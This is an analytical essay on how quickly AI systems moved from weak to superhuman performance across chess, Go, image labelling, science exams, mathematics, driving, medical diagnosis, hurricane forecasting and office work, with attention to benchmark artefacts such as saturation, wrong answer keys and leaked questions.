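*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), an older survey, points in a similar direction. It found that gains from better algorithms were about 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. If chess followed this pattern throughout the crossing, hardware supplied half to two thirds of the points, or 31 to 42 points per doubling. This is near the bottom of the range Grace gave for chess.

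With better software, computers could have matched the best human chess players much sooner. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 PC would have matched Kasparov. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do that three years later. Home computers were powerful enough for champion-level chess 12 years before Rybka topped the human ratings, but the software did not yet exist.

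### The two clocks in Go

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. Go has far more possible moves than chess. After one move by each player, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a Go game in about 130,000. Programmers had also written rules for judging chess positions, but *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody managed to do this for Go. Go programs eventually had to learn from games how to judge positions.

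Progress near the top was then very fast. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1. The public had even less warning, because news of AlphaGo's first wins did not come out until January 2016, as Tyson (2016) noted during the Lee match in March.

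Those five months show how much a crossing can speed up near its end, but they are not comparable with the 30 years in the table because they start at professional level, not beginner level. Thompson and colleagues put the long-run average gain for Go at 84 Elo points a year. On a graph published by DeepMind (2017), the AlphaGo that beat Lee is at about 3500 and Master, a version from the following year, is at about 4750. At the average speed, that gain would have taken 15 years. Games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate gains, but probably not enough to explain a difference this large.

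Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo also used 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. Someone extrapolating from the hobbyists' programs of the 1990s would have had no reason to expect a large company to use that much on Go.

The other clock times one system from the start of its training. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves in 2017 and learned only by playing against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that beat Lee, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, and after 21 days it passed Master. AlphaZero, its successor, was faster. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report how long it took to overtake a leading program in each of three games:

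| Game | Program overtaken | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | under 2 hours |
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 8 hours |

These times are so short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips at once to generate practice games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to do four hours of that work. Groups with less hardware took longer. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that ELF OpenGo, a later program of the same type, became superhuman after two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors, or 28,000 processor-days. KataGo then beat ELF after only 513 processor-days, which shows that the computation needed to reach superhuman play kept falling after programs first achieved it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced KataGo, attributes the saving mainly to better training methods.

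The time the whole field took to improve is the right measure of how long a profession or a government has between the first weak systems and the first superhuman ones. In Go, at least 30 years passed between the first programs that beat beginners and AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie. The time a single system takes to improve in training matters more to a developer deciding how often to test it. Weekly tests of AlphaZero would have found random play at the first test and superhuman play at the next.

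How long AI takes to cross the human range on a new task depends on whether a suitable method already exists. Specialists had tuned shogi programs for years, and these programs had only recently defeated human champions when AlphaZero overtook the best program in an afternoon of training. It used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings as it did for Go. If an existing method works on a task, AI can cross the human range about as fast as a developer can train a system. Otherwise, people first have to find a new method, which took decades in Go.

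### After the crossing

Chess programs kept improving at least as fast after they passed the best human players. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year, compared with an average of 43 while programs were crossing the human range. AI Impacts found that the list followed a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled only four years of normal progress, and part of it came from a move to faster computers by the association that publishes the list.

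On that trend line, programs were 400 points above Carlsen's record rating by about 2014, a lead that would give them an expected score of about 91% against a player with that rating. If we count this as clearly superhuman, chess programs took about 57 years to get there from weak human play, including about 8 years after they overtook the best humans.

Under the AI Futures Project's rule for superintelligence, the transition would end much later. The case study puts professional level at 2200, so the best human is about 680 rating points above it. Superintelligence at chess would begin at twice that gap above the best human, or about 4250. The best program of 2020 was nearly 700 points short of this, although Carlsen at his peak could have expected to score only about 2% against it.

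Chess may not allow a lead that large. Many experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and draws make it hard for one program to build a large lead over another. In November 2026 Pohl tested the newest Stockfish over 3,000 games against the version released that September. The newer version scored 52.2%, and 62% of the games were drawn even though Pohl used openings designed to prevent draws. Stockfish is still improving, however, and has gained about 110 points on Pohl's scale since mid-2023.

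In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play in checkers from the starting position ends in a draw, so no program can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. A program could still improve at beating people who make mistakes.

A huge rating lead in Go doesn't guarantee a win under all conditions. Thompson and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5135 and the human champion, Shin Jinseo, at 3800. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that were trained to find weaknesses in KataGo and beat it by luring it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. KataGo was far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but it was not yet clearly superhuman, because people could beat it with this trick.

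### When people stopped helping the machines

For some years after computers overtook the best players, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone. In 1998, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which players consult programs during the game. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments were open to people, programs and mixed teams known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, even though programs were already superhuman.

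*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) distinguishes augmentation from synergy in teams of a person and a computer. The computer augments the person if the team does better than the person alone. The team has synergy only if it does better than its stronger member alone. Suppose a person plays at 2500, a program at 3000 and the two together at 2900. The program has augmented the person by 400 points, but the team has no synergy because it is 100 points weaker than the program alone.

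People often contributed something other than chess skill. According to Kasparov, managing several programs well in freestyle chess could make up for being a weaker player. Teams compared the programs' suggestions when they differed, and steered the programs away from lines that would waste computing time.

The centaurs' advantage may have been small even while they were winning. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, a 2013 program, to compare their moves from 2005 to 2008 with those of programs playing alone. Centaurs produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish, but their average error was slightly larger than the programs'. Agreement with Stockfish is an imperfect measure of strength, so I give more weight to the average error, which slightly favors the programs, and to the tournament results, which favor the centaurs.

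Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiments help explain how a weaker partner stops being useful. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players rated about 1900, with Leela, which learned by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. In a test where the partners were of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40% against a common opponent and Leela alone scored 35%. The team scored between 48% and 50% with a strong chess program as manager, and 54% with a manager trained only to recognise which partner would do better in a given position.

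The researchers then replaced Leela with successively stronger versions. Both managers still improved on the first of these playing alone, but neither improved on the next two. A manager that could simulate the rest of the game still found enough good moves among Maia's to beat Leela, but the ordinary managers couldn't identify them. A person overruling a much stronger program has the same problem and will usually replace a good move with a worse one.

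In games lasting an hour or two, humans probably stopped adding anything to human-computer teams, known as centaurs, in the early 2010s. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* reports the economist Tyler Cowen's view that teams were generally better than computers alone in 2008 but that this was becoming less true. In 2024, Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* reported that programs had for years been too strong for such teams to make sense. Another program had even taken over choosing between programs. The exact year is uncertain because the big freestyle series ended in 2008, while centaurs were still winning.

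People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, whose rules allow computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes beating the Russian correspondence champion in 2017 with a new move that both people and programs had missed. He then describes a draw from a world championship final that began in 2020, in which he manoeuvred for dozens of moves without breaking through. He won the championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without any wins, which Edwards blames on programs that use neural networks.

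Those draws suggest that by the early 2020s a hard-working expert could rarely find anything that an opponent's computer had missed. They don't prove that people contribute nothing, since every player has a program and no program is entered without a person. In a 2018 comment shared in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern predicted that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years. Counting from Rybka in 2006, ten years looks about right for tournament chess and a few years too short for correspondence chess.

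## Image recognition, examinations and mathematics

Most abilities have no equivalent of chess ratings, so researchers have to build a test and recruit people to take it. They usually recruit only a few people, at one or two levels of skill, and the estimate of how long AI took to cross the human range depends heavily on who those people were.

### Labelling photographs

In the annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs guessed five categories for each photograph and were marked correct if any guess was right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that AI took 3 years to go from untrained to trained human level.

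AI Impacts set the lower baseline by having five people, its own researchers and some friends, label pictures with no time limit. The median person got 19% wrong. The upper baseline is the reported human error rate of 5.1%, which comes from one person who learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred pictures before labelling 1,500 test pictures. The best program of 2010 got 28.2% wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut this to 15.3%, which beat the median untrained person, and in 2015 another network reached 4.5%.

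Neither human baseline is very reliable. The five untrained people ranged from 74% to 89%, so the best of them was still ahead of AlexNet. With only 1,500 pictures, luck could easily have shifted the annotator's error rate by 0.6 points, the 2015 network's entire lead. Someone who had spent as long on ImageNet as grandmasters spend on chess would surely have made fewer mistakes than the annotator, so passing the best possible human labeller probably took more than 3 years.

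Researchers had built image classifiers by 1998 at the latest, so AI spent at least 14 years below the human range and only about 3 inside it. Chess programs, by contrast, played like beginners almost as soon as they could play, then took half a century to reach the top of the human range. This difference fits Alexander's suggestion that the human range is narrow for things that brains evolved to do, such as recognising objects. The range may also be narrow in image recognition because nobody trains for years to label photographs.

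### Graduate science questions

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts so that a web search wouldn't give away the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. It also reports that skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question.

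Each question has four options, so guessing alone earns 25%. If people guess whenever they don't know, the share of answers they really know is (score − 25) / 75. This correction makes the differences clearer:

| Who | Score | Share known |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts | 34% | 12% |
| Best model, late 2023 | 39% | 19% |
| Experts | 65% | 53% |
| Experts, discounting mistakes | 74% | 65% |
| Best model, December 2024 | 87.7% | 84% |
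| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 96.0% | 95% |

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report the first two model scores in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They conclude that models went from well below the experts to above them within about a year. They also find that on tests where AI has overtaken experts, it has repeatedly taken one to two years to do so.

That year covers only part of the range from weak to best human performance. The best model was already ahead of the skilled non-experts when GPQA came out, so AI had passed through the lower part of the range earlier, and nobody recorded it. The top of the range is missing too, because 65% is an average over experts and the best physicist or chemist may have scored far higher. As *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* points out, a model that scores 20% above the average person might be at the 60th percentile or above every genius, and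 we can't tell which from the average alone.

People and models were also tested on different sets of questions. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. New experts would probably score above 65% on Diamond, because the selection removed many questions that experts had got wrong. The models' lead is now large enough that this hardly matters, but it could shift the date when they overtook experts by some months.

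### Scores near 100%

Near the top of a test, error rates show differences in performance more clearly than accuracy does. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the errors, from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, just as going from 50% to 75% does. GPT-6 Astra's GPQA score is only 1.3 times the experts' 74%, but the experts made more than six times as many errors (26% against 4%).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a sets how steeply scores rise. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a large gain in ability there hardly moves the score. Each equal step in ability multiplies the *odds*, the number of right answers for each wrong one, by the same factor. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, from 49 to 99,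 so it takes about the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 67%.

Error rates stop helping once a system makes no errors. If a model answered all 198 Diamond questions correctly, we could be fairly confident that its true error rate was below about 1.5%, but we couldn't tell whether it was one in a hundred or one in a million. We would need harder questions to find out how far above people it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an example from computer security. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the new model scored 100% and its predecessor 78.5%. On a fresh version, built from flaws found in the previous three months, they scored 39% and 5.5%. The new model therefore succeeded about seven times as often as the old one on the second test, compared with about 1.3 times as often on the first.

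### From the Olympiad to research problems

Tests in mathematics range from school exercises to unsolved problems, so AI's progress is easier to follow there. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal standard. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems then needed days of computing. A year later the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, a gold-medal standard. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit.

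The seven-point gain, equal to one problem, understates that year's progress because the conditions had become much harder. The 2025 result is also unusually trustworthy because the problems were new and, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the official judges marked the AI's solutions by the same criteria as the students'.

FrontierMath begins roughly where the Olympiad stops. It consists mostly of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its research-level section. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The best scores on Tier 4 rose as follows:

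| When | Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best at launch | about 5% | original |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| By April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

The corrected version has 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% means it missed one, and Claude Fable 5's 88% means it missed five. Tier 4 has no human score. A specialist could probably solve the problems in their own branch, given enough days, but few people could make much progress on the others. AI must therefore have passed any individual in breadth well before September 2026. It is harder to determine when it passed the relevant specialist on each problem.

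FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check, such as a number or a formula, but mathematicians mostly write proofs. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests proofs on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. In the first round, in February 2026, public models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. In June, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reported that expert referees had accepted at least one proof for seven of ten new problems. By October, the best system had solved nine of another ten, GPT-6 Astra on its own had solved seven, and each problem had been solved by at least one system (First Proof, 2026).

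Nature reported in June that the models hadn't matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. That described the result fairly, but the comparison favoured people. Each problem came from a different specialist who had already solved it with no time limit, so people were guaranteed a perfect score. The AI systems had 24 hours for all ten problems. A single mathematician would be unlikely to solve seven problems from such different fields in a day.

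### Which questions get onto a test

Before the June round, First Proof's contributors tried their problems on leading models, with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none of the ten that went into the final test. About five weeks later, four systems solved seven between them. This rise from 0% to 70% overstates how much AI improved in those five weeks. The organisers were looking for problems that current models couldn't solve, so the starting score was bound to be low. The later systems also had far more time, and three of them ran code that called models repeatedly and checked their work.

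Most recent tests have a milder form of this problem. Researchers have no use for a test that models already pass, or for one on which every model will score zero for years. They therefore write questions slightly too hard for current models, which AI is about to be able to answer. Ho and colleagues observe that most tests saturate within years or even months of their introduction. If AI takes ten years to cross the human range at some skill, and researchers write the test in year eight, the test can record only the last two years.

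Chess doesn't have this distortion, because people settled its rules long before anyone built a computer. ImageNet mostly avoids it too, because the contest was already running when programs were worse than the worst of AI Impacts' five volunteers. The distortion does affect GPQA and FrontierMath, so part of the difference between 49 years for chess and about a year for recent tests comes from when people started measuring. That can't explain the whole difference, because adding several unrecorded years to GPQA's one would still leave the total far short of 49.

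### Wrong answers and leaked questions

A test's official answers can also be wrong. MMLU, an older exam covering many subjects, has errors in 6.5% of its answers, according to research that Margondai and colleagues cite. A model that answers one of those questions correctly is marked wrong, so a perfect model would score about 93.5%. Such errors also distort comparisons of error rates. Suppose 3 in 100 official answers are wrong and a model's score improves from 95% to 96%. Its recorded errors fall by a fifth, from 5 to 4, but its real errors fall by half, from 2 to 1.

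FrontierMath had many more mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released in June fixed or removed 42% of them. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

Progress in the spring of 2026 was fast, but part of the leap from 38% to 88% came from Epoch AI repairing the test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems in the original version, or 38%. If all 19 faulty problems were private, and each marked correct answers as wrong, only 29 were sound. A perfect mathematician would then have scored 60%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 62% of the sound problems. Some of the errors were probably less serious, so the true figure was probably between 38% and 62%.

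Leaked questions raise scores, because a model trained on the questions can reproduce the answers. FrontierMath raised this worry because OpenAI paid for it and had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20, so results on the two sets can be compared. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't have, the opposite of what leakage would produce. With so few problems, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that OpenAI's access raised the score.

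It isn't always clear what counts as a leak. One of First Proof's June problems resembled one that its author, Richard Schwartz, had already solved and published. Three systems solved the new problem by adapting his old proof, and several of the solutions copied his terms and labels without citing him. The new problem hadn't leaked, but much of the method was in print. Mathematicians routinely adapt each other's proofs, although they are expected to say so. In the security test, OpenAI built the fresh version because it worried that models had already seen the old flaws. Some of the fall from 100% to 39% may be due to models having seen the old flaws, and some to the new ones being harder.

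### Whether mathematics has left the human range

Unsolved problems avoid all three distortions. They do not cap performance at the level of the people who wrote the test, they are often older than computers, and they have no known answer that could leak.

The most famous problem solved with AI is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work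 in which Alpöge chose directions and Claude developed the arguments. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

People and AI can also be compared directly by their results on gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. According to OpenAI, the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped to lower it to 186. The AI-assisted reduction was nine times as large as Stadlmann's, although equal reductions needn't be equally hard.

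A few successes could be the lucky ones among a great many attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that successes are announced and failures are not. In October 2026, OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had tried. It posed about 4,000 to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The 372 are 9% of the problems posed, but this isn't quite a success rate because some are only partial results. OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved others.

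Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test. Bloom keeps a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Each model got one attempt per problem and $300 of computing. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 and four other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to 5, including a question Erdős had posed in 1931, but a further 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems all failed. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, which can be far more work than finding them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines to formalise.

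By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). People hadn't solved the other 51 either, or the thousands of problems on which OpenAI published nothing, so these problems show that AI has limits but not whether those limits are above or below ours. The solutions suggest that they are above, because a quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty was solved within about three months, after people had worked on most of the problems for decades.

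Only failures on problems that people have solved count against AI. In June no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem for which the mathematician Larry Guth had a proof of at most eight pages. In October GPT-6 Astra failed on three of ten such problems. A specialist could therefore still beat a leading public model on a well-chosen problem, so AI is not clearly superhuman under the definition used here.

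At proving stated theorems, AI probably passed the best humans during 2026 but was not yet far beyond them. This took about four years, counting from late 2022, when the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that AI passed the average human on technical tests. Only 28 months of that separated an Olympiad silver medal from the Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians also decide what is worth proving, and there is hardly any evidence on how well AI does this. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, and say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it. People chose the Riemann hypothesis and all of Erdős's problems. AI is also weak at explaining its results. In October, referees judged that only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions cited earlier work adequately. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human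 understands the Riemann proof yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

Most mathematicians' work had changed less by August 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints that month acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial part of the research.

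## Driving, medicine, weather forecasting and office work

An AI can pass an exam without being able to do the job the exam is for, so crossing times on tests may be a poor guide to crossing times in paid work. Researchers have compared AI directly with working people in driving, medical diagnosis, hurricane forecasting and office work. They rarely included the weakest or the best practitioners, so most available dates show when AI passed a typical one.

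### Driving

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between drunk or untrained drivers and competent adults. This suggests that AI had passed the weakest drivers by around 2017.

The best later evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. Over about 50 million miles, they had 64 crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, compared with about 200 at the human rate.

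People leave about half of all crashes unreported, whereas for most of this period companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on a driveway. To make the records comparable, the researchers went through 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would probably have reported. In the resulting comparison, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than people in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

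Waymo's own figures, which cover 271 million miles up to June 2026, show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average drivers would have had, close to the Institute's 81%. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the third of injury crashes that people don't report, but the reduction would still be about 74% without this adjustment. The company also counts about 3 crashes with serious injuries where average drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95%.

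An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The rise from 85% to 95% is weak evidence of improvement because the earlier figure was based on about two crashes, if the human rate was the same in both periods.

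All these studies compare Waymo with the average driver, and drunk, drowsy and distracted people make the average worse. If dangerous drivers covered a tenth of all miles and crashed ten times as often per mile as everyone else, the careful majority would crash 47% less than average. A car that crashes 68% less than average would still be safer than they are. The careful majority would match Waymo only if dangerous drivers crashed about 22 times as often per mile as careful ones.

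No one knows whether Waymo beats the best human drivers, because crash records don't show who those drivers are. Human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 5 million miles. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers only 720,000 miles, so most people never have one, even if they are only adequate drivers.

AI therefore took about four to seven years to go from the level Alexander described to better than the average driver, and longer if it had passed the weakest drivers well before 2017. This is much longer than the year or two it has typically taken to overtake experts on recent tests. AI has also passed the average driver only under limited conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its five cities are all warm, so it provides little evidence about how AI drives on the icy roads that Alexander mentioned. No car can yet drive itself under all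 conditions. Other companies don't publish how many driverless miles they cover, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Medicine

In a 2025 study of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a Microsoft system built on AI models diagnosed 80 to 85.5% correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. Margondai and colleagues point out that the physicians were generalists and had to work without the search engines and colleagues they would normally consult. The researchers also had ties to Microsoft, and the journal's cases are exceptionally hard.

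For cases like these, a generalist working from memory is closer to the weak end of the professional range than to the top. The top is presumably a hospital team with specialists, tests and time. Such teams must have solved most of these cases, since the journal had diagnoses to publish. The study shows that AI had passed the weak end by 2025, but not that it had reached the level of the best doctors.

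A large lead on rare cases may also make little difference in ordinary practice. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has an illness this hard to diagnose, and the AI and the doctor are equally accurate on the other 99. A 63-point lead on the hard cases would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points. A clinic comparing its results before and after might not notice the improvement, though it would matter a great deal to that one patient.

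Comparisons between doctors and AI are fairer when both have the same information. For example, both can look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, in the same photograph. But reading photographs is a small part of medicine, and an AI that did it perfectly still couldn't do most of a doctor's job.

Using AI may also lower the human performance it has to beat. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4% before. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, so the doctors may not have lost any skill.

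### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting provides much cleaner evidence, because everyone finds out within days who was right. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast every six hours for each storm and later measures how far the storm was from the predicted position. In 2025 the center began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the average errors for that season in nautical miles:

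| Days ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model was more accurate than the official forecast at most lead times, and its Atlantic error at three days was 18% smaller. The official forecast was slightly better at five days in the Atlantic, but that comparison includes only 59 forecasts. The model's lead grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, the model's five-day errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones.

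The official forecasters could see AI forecasts before issuing their own, so this compared an AI program with people who had access to such programs. In the terms used earlier for chess, AI may have augmented the forecasters, but there was no synergy for storm tracks, because the forecasters with access to AI did worse than the best AI program alone.

AI reached the level of the best human forecasters within its first season of official use, but computers had been close for years. Forecasters measure skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline, which uses only the behaviour of past storms and the current storm's motion. For Atlantic storms three days ahead in 2025, the baseline missed by 293.5 nautical miles. DeepMind's skill was 77%, and the official forecast's was 72%. Over 2023–25, the best single conventional model was only about 5% less skilful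 than the official forecast at most lead times. Nobody has tested novice forecasters, so there is no date for when computers reached the level of weak human forecasters.

People still do better at some parts of the job. In 2025, DeepMind's model predicted storm strength only about as well as the official forecast in the Atlantic, and less well in the eastern Pacific. In 2026 it was again about level with the official forecast, and a method that blends several models and corrects their usual errors did better than both. Forecasters were also better at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly than the models they compared themselves with, according to Cangialosi and colleagues' figures for 2023–25.

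The official forecast is also steadier. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six hours, whereas forecasters wait to see whether a shift lasts. They knowingly give up some accuracy for steadiness, since officials can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner, Local 10 reports. An emergency manager might reasonably have preferred the official forecast despite its larger average error.

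### Office work

GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, compares AI with professionals at producing documents, spreadsheets, presentations and other work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of more than 14 years' experience. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks the AI's work against a professional's on each task without knowing which is which. The usual score is the percentage of tasks on which the AI wins or ties.

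TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives the first results, Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, gives the December one, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the latest:

| Model | Result published | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
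| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Because ties count in the AI's favour, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, it would score 55%. AI probably passed that point in late 2025. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so AI went from losing most comparisons to winning most of them in under two years, about as fast as it has overtaken experts on exams.

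If we convert these scores to the Elo scale used for chess and count ties as wins, GPT-4o was about 340 points below the professionals and GPT-5.5 about 300 above. That is a gain of 640 points in about two years, whereas chess programs gained about 43 a year while crossing the human range. The comparison is loose because scores for office work depend on somebody's opinion, while a chess game has a definite result.

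Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that GDPval's experts agreed with each other about which piece of work was better only 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders would agree that often if each had an 82% chance of picking the better piece. An AI whose work was always slightly better would then win only about 82% of comparisons. GPT-5.5's 84.9% may therefore be close to the highest possible score, unless the AI's work becomes so much better that graders stop disagreeing.

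Graders may also respond to appearance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons when the work was a PowerPoint presentation and 14% when it was plain text. The gap could be due to attractive slides or to differences between the tasks that call for each format.

Since April 2026, OpenAI has reported progress mainly by comparing models with one another. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, gives that model 1748 points on a related rating and GPT-5.5 1494, which means graders would prefer the newer model's work about 81% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on a new version of GDPval with longer projects. AI has evidently kept improving at office work, but these figures don't measure how far ahead of people it is.

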